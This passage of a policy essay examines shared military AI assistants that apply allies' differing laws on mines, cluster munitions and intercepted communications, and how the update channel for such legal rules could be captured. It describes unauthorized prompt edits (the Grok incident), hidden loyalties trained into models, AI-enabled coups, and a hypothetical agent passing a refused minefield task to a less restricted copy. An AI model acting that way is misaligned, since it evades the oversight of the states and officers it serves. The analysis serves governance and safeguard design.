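The weapons treaties fill this gap with their own bans on assistance. Members of the Ottawa Convention on anti-personnel mines may never "in any way" assist, encourage or induce anyone, including a state outside the treaty, to do what the treaty forbids its members. The United Nations text of the Convention on Cluster Munitions has nearly the same ban, without the words "in any way".

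The Ottawa Convention has no clause on joint operations with non-members. Some states, including Canada and the United Kingdom, declared when they joined that merely taking part in such an operation is not assistance prohibited by the treaty. Before writing a state's mine rules, a maintainer has to check whether that state made such a declaration.

The European Convention on Human Rights also binds Germany and Lithuania, but not the United States. It clearly applies abroad when a state's agents hold a prisoner or control an area. Whether it applies to strikes from a distance is less settled. In 2021 the European Court of Human Rights held that the convention did not generally cover the active fighting between Russia and Georgia in 2008. In July 2025 it took a broader view and held Russia responsible under the convention for planned attacks across Ukraine. It remains unclear how far this ruling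 applies to a single coalition air strike.

Germany's constitution adds duties. Two Yemenis asked the Federal Constitutional Court to make the government act against American drone strikes that relied on the US base at Ramstein. The court rejected their complaint in July 2025 but held that Germany can have a duty to protect people abroad if there is a sufficient link to German state authority and a serious danger of systematic violations of international law. A German officer who helps plan a strike has a closer link to it than a government that hosts a relay station, but the duty would still require a serious danger of systematic violations.

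### The dispute over Article 21

Article 21 of the Convention on Cluster Munitions was meant to settle what members may do alongside non-members, but governments and campaigners disagree about what it means. Paragraph 3 lets members take part in military cooperation and operations with non-members that might use cluster munitions, "notwithstanding the provisions of Article 1", which contains the ban on assistance. Under paragraph 4, this does not authorize a member to make, acquire, stockpile, transfer or use the weapons itself, or to expressly request their use when it alone controls the choice of munitions. Paragraph 2 requires members to make their best efforts to discourage non-members from using them.

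The British government defends the permissive reading, under which paragraph 3 lifts the ban on assistance during joint operations. In Hansard's *Cluster Munitions Convention* (2025), the official record of a House of Lords debate, a minister told peers that British forces had worked with non-members since 2010, including in combat. British law makes it a crime to breach the treaty's prohibitions but gives personnel in joint operations a defence. In Canada's parliament, a speaker quoted on openparliament.ca described Article 21 as a transition provision that let states join while their allies remained outside.

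Under the strict reading, the ban on assistance always applies. Human Rights Watch's *Staying True to the Ban on Cluster Munitions* (2009) argues that paragraph 3 does not suspend the ban. Human Rights Watch (2010) later concludes that members may join an operation only if their part in it does not assist a prohibited act. A Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor factsheet (2011) adds that a treaty cannot sensibly require states to discourage the use of a weapon and also let them encourage it. It also cites leaked diplomatic cables showing that the United States, which never joined the treaty, worked to influence the negotiations on this point.

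The best argument for the permissive reading is the phrase "notwithstanding the provisions of Article 1", which would achieve little if Article 1 applied exactly as before. Paragraph 4 bans only certain express requests, which also suggests that the treaty permits some others. But paragraph 3 permits "cooperation and operations" without mentioning helping an ally to use the weapon, and calculating where the bomblets will fall is hard to reconcile with discouraging the attack.

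*Interoperability and National Legislation* (2012), from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), takes a middle position. The ICRC accepts that members may be associated with an ally's use of cluster munitions through a joint operation, but it considers some acts inconsistent with the treaty, including transporting the weapons, training others to use them, specifically asking others to use them, and ordering their use. It distinguishes ordering their use from passing on someone else's order within a chain of command. Its view on requests is stricter than paragraph 4 because it applies regardless of who controls the choice of munitions.

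National laws also differ on how much help a soldier may give in joint operations. According to the ICRC, a New Zealand soldier commits no offence "merely by engaging" in joint activities, which seems to leave direct help a crime. Ireland's statute exempts acts done in planning or conducting such operations, but its government has since explained that the exemption covers only unintended help or help with a remote or indirect connection to the banned act. Loading the Irish statute into the AI system without that explanation would give Irish officers too much freedom.

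The disagreement continues. Human Rights Watch (2024) told a meeting of the treaty's members that most of them appear to regard foreign stockpiling of cluster munitions as banned, while a few take the opposite view. The middle reading fits the whole article best, but a company should not choose a reading for an alliance. Each government has to state in writing which reading its officers must follow. Until it does, the assistant should follow the strict reading for those officers and refer doubtful requests to a lawyer.

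### Working out whose law applies

Before an assistant can apply any of these rules, it has to determine whose law governs the request. Kolt and colleagues list several candidates: the place where the system operates, the place where its servers are, the country of its developer, deployer or user, and the places where people feel the effects. They leave open who should choose among these, since legislators, courts, developers and users all have some claim to decide.

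On the technical side, they suggest supplementing the system prompts and legal libraries they recommend with live location data, information about the user or deployer, and agreements that name the applicable law. They also call for testing whether systems identify the right jurisdiction in practice.

An AI system shared by military allies should start with the user's verified identity and national chain of command, and then check the host country's law and any agreement among the allies. Location is a poor first test because a German officer serving in Lithuania remains subject to German law on weapons, even if the assistant runs on an American company's server. Nationality isn't always enough either, because an officer on exchange may hold a post in another state's army and remain subject to some of the home state's law.

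One request can also involve several states' laws. If a Lithuanian intercepts a message, a German summarizes it and an American uses the summary to choose a target, a single field for "applicable jurisdiction" would omit two of the three states. The assistant needs separate fields for the state that supplied the data, the state whose officer makes the request, and the state that will act on the answer.

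### What NATO has published

NATO already has a shared AI platform, the Maven Smart System. It reached full technical operational capability on 22 June 2026, and NATO's security board has cleared it for the alliance's classified network (Joint Warfare Centre, *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability*, 2026). The platform connects command systems across NATO and can run models from different companies, including France's Mistral. The announcement mentions respect for national sovereignty but does not explain how the platform handles a request lawful for one ally but unlawful for another.

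The alliance's digital strategy, which NATO (2026) published in January, comes closer. It calls for standard data labels and access controls so that members can share data in line with policy, and for "preserving national data sovereignty". Much of the strategy is advice to members, but that advice becomes mandatory when they join a shared network for a NATO-led operation. NATO could therefore require every member to label its data with legal conditions before connecting. The strategy's principles and objectives do not include this requirement or mention national caveats.

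NATO's revised AI strategy repeats the six principles of responsible use that members endorsed in 2021, including lawfulness. NATO describes them as a baseline that does not supersede national or international obligations. This leaves every ally's law in place, but it doesn't help an engineer when two of those laws conflict. The AI handbook of the JAPCC, a NATO-accredited centre for air power, also stresses compliance with humanitarian law, NATO's principles and national legal frameworks.

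Maj. Gen. Paul Lynch, who directs NATO's intelligence policy, said in May 2026 that the alliance still needs common standards for documenting AI models and attributing their output. Breaking Defense's *NATO needs policies, standards for sharing AI-enhanced geospatial intel* (2026) describes his example of a commander who receives contradictory reports from two members' national models. He also said that the 32 members have 32 classification systems, and that commercial data mostly enters NATO's systems through "exceptions and workarounds". He expects the next three years to determine whether NATO sets standards before the technology outpaces them.

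Public documents show a working platform and general principles, but little about how the alliance builds different national laws into one AI system, though classified arrangements may exist. Ownership of the software is also unsettled. *NATO's digital arsenal*, from the European Council on Foreign Relations, notes that after the Ankara summit the allies still had to decide who would provide and maintain shared software, and on what terms.

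### Three ways to build a shared system

The allies could apply the strictest rule to everyone. Zwanenburg knows of no multinational operation that has done this in general. He suspects states fear that rules they follow only as policy will later be treated as proof of binding custom. Coalitions have accepted narrower versions. In 2009 the American general Stanley McChrystal restricted air strikes by the whole force in Afghanistan beyond what the law required. He did so mainly to keep the population's support, but the restrictions also made the allies' rules more uniform.

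This design needs only one set of rules, which a joint legal office could maintain, and an officer can't escape a limit by switching profiles. But it denies the less restricted allies options that their own legislatures have left open. As with two versions of one state's law, it can also be hard to tell which rule is strictest. The Netherlands, for example, has applied the law of war as policy even where it did not consider that law formally applicable. This may be less strict than applying human rights law, because the law of war permits attacks on military objectives that human rights law might forbid.

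Under this design, a change in one ally's law can have odd effects on the others. Suppose a German court rules in the middle of an operation that German forces need a judge's approval before sharing intercepted messages with allies. The strictest rule would then require American forces to get a judge's approval too, and American law may provide no judge with that power. When an ally loosens its law, the group's rule stays the same as long as another ally keeps the stricter law. Lithuania's departure from the cluster munitions treaty would have changed nothing for a group that included Germany, but if Germany were the last member still bound by the treaty, its departure would end the ban for everyone at once.

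The second design gives each state a legal profile, the software equivalent of national caveats. Each government writes and updates its own rules, so the German ruling would change only the German profile. The other allies would keep using the system but might lose access to some German messages. This design is the easiest to agree on because no ally has to accept another's law.

Giving each state its own legal profile is the hardest arrangement to keep consistent. An alliance of 32 states needs 32 profiles, each with its own tests. Because the rules on assistance depend on who is helping whom, there are also 32 × 31 = 992 combinations of a helping state and a receiving state. Many would share the same rule, but someone has to confirm that. A state with few military lawyers may leave its profile out of date for months.

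The third design has a common core that no user can switch off, plus national additions. The core would contain prohibitions that every ally already accepts, such as those on deliberately attacking civilians and torturing prisoners. Each state could add limits for its own officers and data but could not remove anything from the core. A joint office would maintain the core, and each government would maintain its own additions. If the German ruling affected only the German additions, Germany could update them on its own. A change to the core would be slower because the allies would have to agree to it.

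*AI and the Dangerous Fiction of 'All Lawful Use'* (Allison-Hope and Levine, 2026) supports a core of this kind, although it is about companies that sell AI to governments. It argues that a company that lets the United States use its product for anything lawful there will find it harder to refuse a government whose laws permit abuses, and it proposes international human rights and humanitarian law as the common standard instead. Those bodies of law would supply good material for the core, but allies would still need national additions. For example, the United States and many of its allies define military objectives differently, so they would apply "Never attack a civilian object" differently to an oil field whose exports pay for the enemy's army.

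A common core with national additions is the best of the three approaches for most alliances. It keeps the flexibility of caveats and stops a badly written profile from permitting the worst acts. The core has to stay short, or allies will not finish negotiating it. This approach also allows data to stay under national control, as the Atlantic Council proposes for a shared intelligence cloud in which allies own their data but process it together.

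### An assistant shared by the United States, Germany and Lithuania

Suppose American, German and Lithuanian officers share a planning assistant at a headquarters in Lithuania, where Germany is stationing a brigade. Germany belongs to both weapons treaties, Lithuania has left both, and the United States has joined neither. Sarens's *Article 21 of the Convention on Cluster Munitions* names the United States among the major powers missing from the cluster munitions treaty. The table shows the main rules their profiles need.

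| Subject | United States | Germany | Lithuania |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-personnel mines | Outside the Ottawa Convention. The amended mines protocol applies, and department policy may add limits | The Ottawa Convention bans use and any assistance | Free of the Ottawa ban since 27 December 2025. The amended mines protocol still applies |
| Cluster munitions | Outside the convention. The general law of war applies, and department policy may add limits | The convention bans use and assistance, subject to Article 21 | Free of the convention's ban since 6 March 2025. The general law of war applies |
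| Intercepted communications | The Fourth Amendment and surveillance statutes mainly protect Americans and people in the country. Section 702 certifications run until March 2027, and Executive Order 12333 governs much other collection abroad | The constitution also protects foreigners abroad and limits sharing with foreign services. The European Convention applies | The European Convention and national intelligence law apply. A Lithuanian lawyer must confirm the rules for military collection abroad |

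Germany has the strictest rules on mines and cluster munitions. German law also makes it a crime to promote someone else's use of either weapon, except as the treaties permit.

No single state has the strictest rules on every aspect of handling intercepted messages, so the assistant would have to combine protections from several states to satisfy them all. American law gives Americans protections that it largely withholds from foreigners abroad. In 2020 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court held that the country's foreign intelligence service must respect the privacy of foreigners in other countries, and it set conditions for passing their messages to foreign services. The European Court of Human Rights held in 2021 that a state sharing messages from bulk interception must make sure that the recipient has safeguards against abuse.

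The mines row also shows how a change in one state's legal obligations can affect another state's work. On 26 December 2025, a German officer could help plan Lithuanian obstacles knowing that the Ottawa Convention barred Lithuania from using anti-personnel mines. The next day, the Convention no longer bound Lithuania. German law had not changed, but the German profile now needed a check that the Lithuanian plan contained no such mines. A change in one ally's law should therefore trigger a review of every profile whose users help that ally.

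### A German request for an American strike

Suppose fighting has begun and a German officer in this headquarters asks the assistant to locate enemy rocket launchers near a river crossing and find the time when a strike would endanger the fewest civilians. An American artillery battery will carry out the strike. The assistant draws on drone footage and on messages intercepted by German forces.

The assistant first confirms the officer's identity and loads the German profile. German limits apply even though the officer works in Lithuania and the server may belong to an American company. The common core also applies, and it permits the request because rocket launchers are military objectives for all three states and the officer wants to protect civilians.

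The request doesn't mention which weapon the battery will use, so the assistant has to check the strike plan or ask. If the plan specifies a single explosive warhead, it can continue the work. If the plan includes anti-personnel mines scattered by artillery, the assistant should refuse, because the Ottawa Convention forbids Germany to assist in any way and has no equivalent of Article 21.

Cluster munitions are harder. On the strict reading, a German officer who knows that the battery will use them should not supply the coordinates. On the permissive reading, the officer may, so long as Germany does not itself use the weapons or expressly request them when the choice of munitions is exclusively its own. The ICRC does not list supplying coordinates among the acts inconsistent with the treaty, but its list is not complete. The German profile has to contain the government's written answer on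 whether the officer may supply the coordinates. If the government has not given one, the assistant should withhold them and send the request to the German red card holder. On any reading, the assistant should refuse to recommend cluster munitions for the job. It can also remind the officer of Germany's duty to discourage their use.

The intercepted messages need a separate check. Each should have a label showing who collected it, under what authority, and whether an ally may use it for targeting. If a message needs approval before it can be shared with the Americans, the assistant can leave it out and tell the officer that the estimate of civilian movements is now less reliable. If the officer isn't told, the strike could be more dangerous for the people the rule protects.

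The American battery then receives the coordinates, the estimate and the German conditions. The American profile checks the strike again under American law, and an American commander decides whether to fire. If the battery switches to cluster munitions an hour later, the assistant should notify the German red card holder. Germany can't take back coordinates it has already sent, but its officers can stop sending corrections. Germany's legal position is much stronger if it helped without knowing about the switch than if it keeps helping after it finds out.

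### How shared systems fail

The system may load the wrong state's legal profile. If it chooses the profile by terminal, a German officer who borrows an American colleague's computer gets American rules on cluster munitions. If it chooses by location, every foreign officer in Lithuania gets Lithuanian rules. The profile should follow the user's login, and the screen should show which state's rules are active. When the system can't identify the user, it should give only answers that every profile permits.

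A task may also pass to the least restricted ally. Coalitions do this openly, as when the A-10s replaced the F-16s, and it is lawful if the new state makes its own decision. An AI agent could make the same transfer in seconds without anyone deciding to. If the German profile refuses to design a minefield, the agent might send the request to a copy running under American rules and return the finished plan to the German officer. Germany would then have obtained a plan its officer could not lawfully request, and the request itself might count as encouraging a banned act. A refused task should go to the refusing state's red card holder. Another ally may take it up only if one of its own officers starts the request, and the refusing state's data and unfinished work should stay with that state unless its officer releases them.

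Shared data may lose its legal conditions. A German message labelled "not for targeting" goes into a summary, an analyst copies the summary onto a map, and the map reaches an American targeting team with no label at all. The usual remedy is to make every product inherit the conditions of everything used to produce it. This quickly becomes burdensome. If one report in ten carries a restriction, a summary of 20 independent reports contains at least one restricted report with probability

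1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88%.

Officers will be tempted to ignore or remove the labels if nearly every summary is restricted. The assistant should therefore record which report each sentence came from, so that it can produce a second version without the restricted parts. If a restricted part matters, the ally that supplied it should name a duty officer who can release it, because the restriction will fail in a crisis if nobody can lift it in time.

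## How control of updates can become control of the system

In the shared headquarters, whoever edits the Lithuanian profile decides what every Lithuanian officer can get from the planning assistant. Any AI legal specification gives its editors similar power, because a system that reliably follows its current legal rules is only as safe as the process that sets them. Someone who wants help with something unlawful can change the rules instead of trying to make the system break them, and the system will then reliably help.

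A legal specification's update channel consists of the people, procedures and technical access used to change it. Capture means one person or a small group gains control of that channel and uses it for their own ends.

### Replacing the officials who might refuse

*Law-Following AI* argues that the possibility of soldiers and officials refusing orders is a significant safeguard against tyranny. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that advanced AI could remove this safeguard. A head of state could replace soldiers with autonomous weapons and press the military to make them prioritize his commands over formal legal limits. He might not need the whole army, since coups have succeeded with a few battalions that kept other forces from intervening. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar are discussing AI that outperforms top human experts at tasks such as weapons development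 and strategic planning, and they make no claim about how many leaders would attempt a coup.

Both works recommend law-following AI as part of the remedy. But an AI system's refusal to follow an illegal order depends partly on a specification that someone can edit, whereas an official's refusal comes from conscience, fear of prison and some knowledge of the law, which a superior can't change overnight.

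Some people do not see refusal by officials as a safeguard. The executive order in Ballotpedia's *Restoring Accountability to Policy Influencing Positions Within the Federal Workforce* (2025) criticizes career employees for "resisting and undermining" their leaders' policies, and argues that any power these employees hold comes from an elected president. The criticism is fair when an employee blocks a lawful policy because they dislike it. A law-following AI would do better than such an employee because it would carry out the policy but still refuse an unlawful order.

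O'Keefe and colleagues also prefer to limit AI with enacted law rather than moral principles, because enacted law is more legitimate, comes from a short list of recognized sources, and has procedures for settling disputes about its meaning. The more a government relies on those advantages, the more it matters who decides what counts as lawful.

### A captured legislature

The most orderly way to change what such a system will do is to change the law. Kim Lane Scheppele's *Autocratic Legalism* (2018) describes elected leaders who use their majorities to dismantle the checks on their power by legal means. Hungary is a leading example. In 2010 Viktor Orbán's party and its small ally won about 53% of the vote but more than two-thirds of the seats, enough to amend the constitution alone. They changed the rules so that they could nominate constitutional judges without the opposition's agreement.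 They also lowered the retirement age for judges from 70 to 62, which affected roughly a tenth of the judiciary. Hungary's Constitutional Court and the EU's Court of Justice both ruled against the new age in 2012, but by then the government had filled many of the posts.

Hungary's surveillance law also changed in 2011, when a counter-terrorism unit gained the power to secretly search homes and monitor communications with the approval of the justice minister instead of a judge. For the next five years, an AI system that followed the amended law would have checked for the minister's approval and gone ahead, correctly applying valid domestic law. In *Szabó and Vissy v. Hungary* (2016), the European Court of Human Rights held that these powers violated the right to privacy, partly because the approval came from a politician.

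An observer can see every step of this route, and a watch list would record each act, its date and the vote. The combined effect is harder to see because individual acts often resemble rules in established democracies. Many countries make judges retire at a fixed age, and British ministers approved interception warrants without a judge until Parliament changed the system in 2016. The purpose behind a series of such acts may not become clear until the checks are gone.

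Kolt and colleagues hold that a robustly aligned AI system would refuse to comply with laws that support genocide or slavery. They also warn that a system free to choose which laws to follow could erode the rule of law, and they suggest international human rights as a possible standard where domestic law violates those rights. In Hungary, that standard would have helped only if someone outside the government's control had written it into the system and judged the surveillance law correctly before the court did.

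### Interpretation inside the executive branch

A single lawyer can change how the government reads a statute without a vote in the legislature. In October 2001 President George W. Bush authorized the National Security Agency to intercept certain international communications of people in the United States without the court orders required by the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA). A month later John Yoo, a lawyer in the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, wrote an opinion supporting the programme. He argued that Congress had not clearly restricted the president's power to conduct warrantless searches for national security, although FISA had made its procedures and those of the criminal wiretap law the "exclusive means" for such surveillance. According to a 2009 report by five inspectors general, the White House had cleared nobody else in Yoo's office to know about the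 programme, so no colleague there could check his work.

New leaders of the office reviewed the opinion and concluded in March 2004 that part of the programme lacked legal support. The acting attorney general, James Comey, refused to certify the programme, and the White House renewed it without his certification. Comey, the FBI director and others prepared to resign, and Bush then modified the programme. The officials' refusal worked here, but it took more than two years and depended on a few senior people gaining access to the opinion. The *New York Times* revealed the surveillance in December 2005. In 2007 a federal appeals court ordered the dismissal of a leading challenge because the plaintiffs couldn't show that the NSA had intercepted their own communications.

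An executive order of February 2025 makes internal dissent of this kind harder. *Ensuring Accountability for All Agencies* (Executive Order 14215; Trump, 2025) bars executive branch employees from advancing legal interpretations that contradict those of the president and the attorney general. It makes the two officials' opinions "controlling on all employees in the conduct of their official duties" (govinfo, 2025).

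*Law-Following AI* explains that even before the order, presidents could issue legal interpretations that bind the executive branch, usually through the attorney general and the Office of Legal Counsel. The order doesn't bind courts or repeal any criminal statute. But a maintainer inside an agency who put a different interpretation into an AI system could now be violating a presidential order.

*Law-Following AI* leaves open whether Congress could require the executive branch's AI agents to refuse a president's interpretation of the law without intruding on presidential authority. It considers two other ways for an agent to interpret the law. An agent could use its own judgment, but it might then act on radically unorthodox conclusions. It could instead predict how a court would rule, without counting on improper ways of winning such as bribing a judge, hiding evidence or obtaining a pardon.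 Prediction ties the agent to an authority outside the executive branch, but it is little help with rules that no court is likely to consider. A programme's secrecy can keep courts from deciding such a question for years, as it did with the 2001 surveillance.

The same problem affects the OpenAI contract, whose amended text bars "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. The EFF, a digital-rights group, asks who decides what "unconstrained" means. It argues that the government has long read "applicable law" loosely while fighting to keep courts from ruling. The EFF campaigns against government surveillance, but the history of the 2001 programme supports its argument.

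An outside observer would see that the statute's wording had not changed and that the specification cited it correctly. The new opinion, the facts its author assumed and any dissent within the department would stay hidden until someone published or leaked them.

### Law that the public cannot read

A court can also approve secret law. From 2006, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court ordered phone companies to give the NSA their customers' call records in bulk, showing who had called whom, when and for how long. The orders relied on Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which by then let the FBI ask the court for orders to produce "any tangible things" relevant to an authorized investigation. The government argued that the whole collection was relevant because searching it would turn up some records that mattered. The court did not issue an opinion explaining this reading of the statute until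 August 2013, after Edward Snowden's leaks had exposed the programme.

In *ACLU v. Clapper* (2015), the federal appeals court for New York, Connecticut and Vermont held that Section 215 had never authorized bulk collection. The government read "relevant" so broadly that the word would hardly have limited anything. It argued that Congress had accepted this interpretation by renewing the section in 2010 and 2011, but the court answered that Congress could not have ratified a programme that the public and many members of Congress did not know about. Congress banned bulk collection under the section in June 2015, and the programme ended that November.

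An AI system that followed the surveillance court's orders would have helped search these records for nine years, and it would have passed tests based on its own specification. The public could read the statute and hear occasional warnings from senators who knew the secret interpretation. Ron Wyden told the Senate in 2011 that Americans would be "stunned" and "angry" when they learned of that interpretation, but classification rules kept him from explaining it.

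With AI, an agency could keep such a secret more easily. The phone-records programme needed analysts, engineers and company lawyers, and one contractor was able to expose it. If only an author and an approving lawyer read a classified entry before software applies it, far fewer people could expose it. The agency could also publish a specification that quotes the statute accurately while its classified copy contains a different reading of the same words.

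### Staff who can edit the instructions

An employee who can rewrite an AI system's prompt can change its behavior without any official changing or reinterpreting a law. On 14 May 2025 Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began inserting claims about "white genocide" in South Africa into answers on the social network X. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* describes a user who asked about a baseball player's salary and got an explanation of the genocide claim and an anti-apartheid song. The answers stopped within a few hours, and many were deleted.

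xAI ignored reporters' questions for more than a day before it posted an explanation. In the statement quoted in 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025), xAI blamed "an unauthorized modification" of the bot's prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time. The change told Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. xAI had a review process for prompt changes, but it "was circumvented", according to the statement in Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). The company promised further checks to keep employees from changing the prompt without review.

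Much about the incident remains unknown. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* notes that xAI did not disclose what had happened to the staff responsible. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) adds that xAI had also blamed an unauthorized change for an incident that February. Grok's prompts later appeared on GitHub, a public code-sharing site, where outsiders could at least compare versions. The explanation of what went wrong comes from xAI itself, but even if it is accurate, the company had a review process and still failed to stop one edit from reaching the public.

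Users noticed this edit because it was clumsy and caused strange answers about baseball. If someone removed a single warrant rule from an intelligence system, analysts would see only that some searches the system used to refuse now went through, and they might assume that the law had changed. Outsiders would not see the editor's name, the earlier text or the reason for the edit, and an editor with enough access might be able to erase them from the logs.

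A change made through training would be harder to find because it leaves no text to read. Davidson and colleagues consider leaders of AI companies the greatest risk here. A chief executive could direct AI systems to build a hidden loyalty into the next generation of models, which could pass it on to their successors. Researchers have built demonstration models that conceal a goal until they can act on it, but a loyalty passed from one generation to the next is still hypothetical.

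### False or altered legal sources

Someone with no access to the prompt may still be able to corrupt the legal texts a system consults, for example by introducing a forged directive, a genuine statute with one word altered, or a real ruling with the wrong date. Official records also contain accidental errors, such as the UN record that misdated Lithuania's withdrawal notice by a year.

Language models tend to favour sources that appear official. When given conflicting information, the open-weight models tested in *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) favoured information from institutions, such as governments and newspapers, over information from individuals and social media. This is usually sensible, but it would also lead a model to favour a forged government document over an accurate correction from an individual.

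Schuster and colleagues studied conflicts between sources in general, not forged statutes. In an experiment closer to the legal problem, Shah and colleagues found that an official-looking but incomplete record led AI checkers to miss internet standards that newer ones had replaced.

The system would give a confident answer with a citation, and a reader who checked the citation in the same corrupted library would find text that supports the answer. To discover the alteration, they would need a copy that the forger couldn't alter. Even then, they might not learn who changed the text or how many earlier answers had relied on it.

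### One change reaches every copy

Human officials face pressure through all five routes. They apply the statutes of captured legislatures, follow their department's legal opinions, work under secret rules, take instructions from supervisors and rely on documents that may be false. Many comply, as the years of phone-records collection show. But a government that relies on people usually has to get many of them to comply separately.

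Consider an unlawful operation that needs 50 officials, each of whom has a 5% chance of refusing, independently of the others. The chance that nobody refuses is

0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 8%.

Fifty copies of one AI model doing the work under one specification might all make the same decision. If they do, and the chance that they refuse is also 5%, the operation goes ahead without a refusal 95% of the time.

The calculation overstates how likely officials are to refuse. Leaders pick staff they expect to comply, and people in the same office tend to fear the same things, so their decisions aren't independent. A leader can also replace an official who refuses, but looking for a replacement takes time and gives the first official a chance to warn a judge, a legislator or a journalist.

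A new interpretation also moves slowly through a bureaucracy. Supervisors have to explain it, lawyers raise objections, and someone keeps the old memo. An edit to a shared system prompt can reach every copy of an AI system at its next request. Unless the system keeps earlier versions, no copy can compare the new rule with the old one.

Uniform behaviour can also protect the law. Nobody can threaten a copy of the model with dismissal or offer it a promotion, so if the specification is intact and the model follows it, the system will refuse an unlawful order even in an office where the human staff would have given in. An update that corrects an error also reaches every copy as quickly as the error did.

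A single honest mistake also spreads to every copy. *Law-Following AI* gives the example of a district judge whose ruling changes how every law-following agent interprets a law. Even a judge acting in good faith could spread an idiosyncratic legal philosophy across the whole government this way. The paper suggests sending such disputes first to a panel of randomly chosen judges from around the country.

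### Freezing the rules against a legitimate change

A person can also control a system by preventing changes to its rules. A developer with sole power to update a model might leave an old rule in place because it dislikes the new statute. It may mean well, as OpenAI said it did when it claimed that its contract preserved today's surveillance limits. But a company that can preserve old limits can also preserve old permissions, or withhold a required update until an agency renews its contract. The EFF wants companies to keep their commitments on surveillance, but it also argues that civil liberties should not depend on a few people, whether chief executives or Pentagon officials.

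A government can make its rules hard for its successors to change. Hungary's 2011 constitution put parts of tax, pension and family policy into "cardinal" laws, which parliament can amend only with a two-thirds majority of the members present. A later government with only an ordinary majority could not amend them.

An outgoing government could do something similar with an AI legal specification without passing any law. After losing an election, it might give a board of its own appointees control over every update for ten years. If the new parliament then repealed an emergency power to search messages without a warrant, the board could refuse to add the repeal to the specification. The system would keep running the searches even though officials knew the power had been repealed.

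Frozen prohibitions can protect a faction, even though they seem safer because the government can ask people to do the work that the system refuses. For example, a rule against searching former ministers' official messages could block a lawful corruption inquiry, because an agency that had replaced most of its analysts with AI might have no practical way to do the search by hand.

The most dangerous rule to freeze may be the one that identifies who can give orders. A US president's term ends at noon on 20 January. Suppose a military system's specification names the outgoing president rather than the office, and only his staff can approve a correction. The system would keep taking his orders after he became a private citizen. Davidson and colleagues also warn that people who had seized power could use AI systems to preserve their goals far into the future, although other countries might stop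 a group that controlled only one state.

To an outside observer, a deliberate freeze on updates looks much like an ordinary delay. The version number would stay the same after a new law took effect, and the explanation would be that testing or legal review was still under way, which is plausible because real updates need both. Only internal records would show whether anyone was trying to finish the work or had been ordered to stop.

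### When following the law prevents abuse

Suppose a president orders AI agents to kill an election rival. If the agents reliably follow rules that no one has tampered with, they will refuse, because killing the rival is murder and the president can't amend the murder statutes alone. To get their help, he would first have to change the law, its interpretation or the system's record of it.

Unlike a new statute, an executive opinion could be quick and secret. In July 2010 the Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the federal law against killing Americans abroad did not prohibit a strike on Anwar al-Awlaki, a US citizen in Yemen whom the government considered an operational leader of al-Qaeda's branch there. A US drone strike killed him in September 2011, but the public first read a redacted version of the opinion in 2014, after a court ordered its release. The opinion relied on the existence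 of an armed conflict and on specific claims about Awlaki, so it does not support killing a political rival. But an AI system given the same opinion might have had no way to check the government's claims.

Requiring an AI system to follow the law protects people best against someone who can give the system orders but can't set its rules, such as a rogue officer or an agency head acting alone. It can also protect them against a president if the legislature and courts are independent and their decisions reach the system unaltered. The protection is stronger for public, plainly worded prohibitions, such as the ban on murder, than for surveillance rules that depend on a word like "relevant". It is weakest when the same person controls both the orders and the rules, and there is none when the law authorizes the abuse.

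Kolt and colleagues accept much of this. They treat legal compliance as a minimum that other safety measures must supplement. They also worry about systems that never resist a law or contest an entrenched interpretation, because people have sometimes exposed unjust laws by disobeying them.

A limit may be useful even if an abuser can change it. Instead of just giving the order, the president needs someone to pass an act, write an opinion, edit the instructions or forge a source before the agents will help. Each step takes time, involves at least one person who could object, and may leave evidence if the people who want the change can't erase the record of it.

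## Deciding who must approve an update

Without an approval procedure that requires other people's agreement, one person can change an AI system's legal rules for their own ends. The procedure must also let an honest maintainer load a new warrant rule within 72 hours, so requiring more signatures is not always an improvement.

### What each approver knows

| Approver | Knows best | Answers to | Could abuse the role by |
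|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | How the model behaves and what a change might break | Customers, contracts and courts, but no voters | Blocking a lawful change, or adding limits or loyalties of its own |
| Ministry lawyers | Statutes and the government's reading of them, including secret opinions | The minister and professional rules | Reading the law to suit the minister |
| Military lawyers | The law of war and how a rule works in an operation | The chain of command and military law | Approving whatever a commander wants |
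| Legislature | What it meant to allow | Voters | Loosening limits for the majority's benefit |
| Court | What the law means, with binding effect | Higher courts and its published reasons | Spreading one judge's unusual reading |
| Independent auditor | Whether the installed rules match the approved ones | Whoever hires, licenses or dismisses the auditor | Going easy on a client |

A developer's engineers can test whether a new rule about citizens has also made the model refuse searches for foreigners, but they have no special authority on what a statute means. A military lawyer would notice that requiring an officer to approve every target could disable a missile defence system. But that lawyer takes orders from the commanders the rule restrains.

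Legislatures and courts are more independent, but the US Constitution limits how they can take part. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let one house of Congress overturn an executive decision. Congress can therefore require notice of an update and a waiting period, but it has to pass a statute to stop the update. Federal courts decide only actual disputes, so a maintainer can't ask a judge to approve each draft entry. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court comes closest to approving updates in advance, since it reviews the agencies' search procedures every year.

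Each approver should sign a specific statement instead of the update as a whole. The ministry lawyer can state that an entry correctly reflects a named act as of a named date, the developer can state that the release passed its tests, and the auditor can state that the installed files are the ones the lawyer read. If the system later runs an unlawful search, an investigator can work out whose statement was false.

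### A procedure for loosening and tightening

For a change that loosens a rule, an agency could use this procedure:

1. The maintainer publishes the old text, the new text, the law behind the change and the names of the approvers.
2. Anyone may object during the next 30 days, and the approvers have to answer serious objections in writing.
3. At least three of five approvers sign.
4. The system applies the new rule once the 30 days are over and the law has taken effect.

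The waiting period does no harm if a legislature passes the act in March and it takes effect in July, but if the act takes effect at once, the system refuses some lawful requests for a month.

An update that tightens restrictions should be approved faster, because waiting would leave the system helping people break the new law. One approver could put it into effect the same day, since a wrongly refused search can usually be run later.

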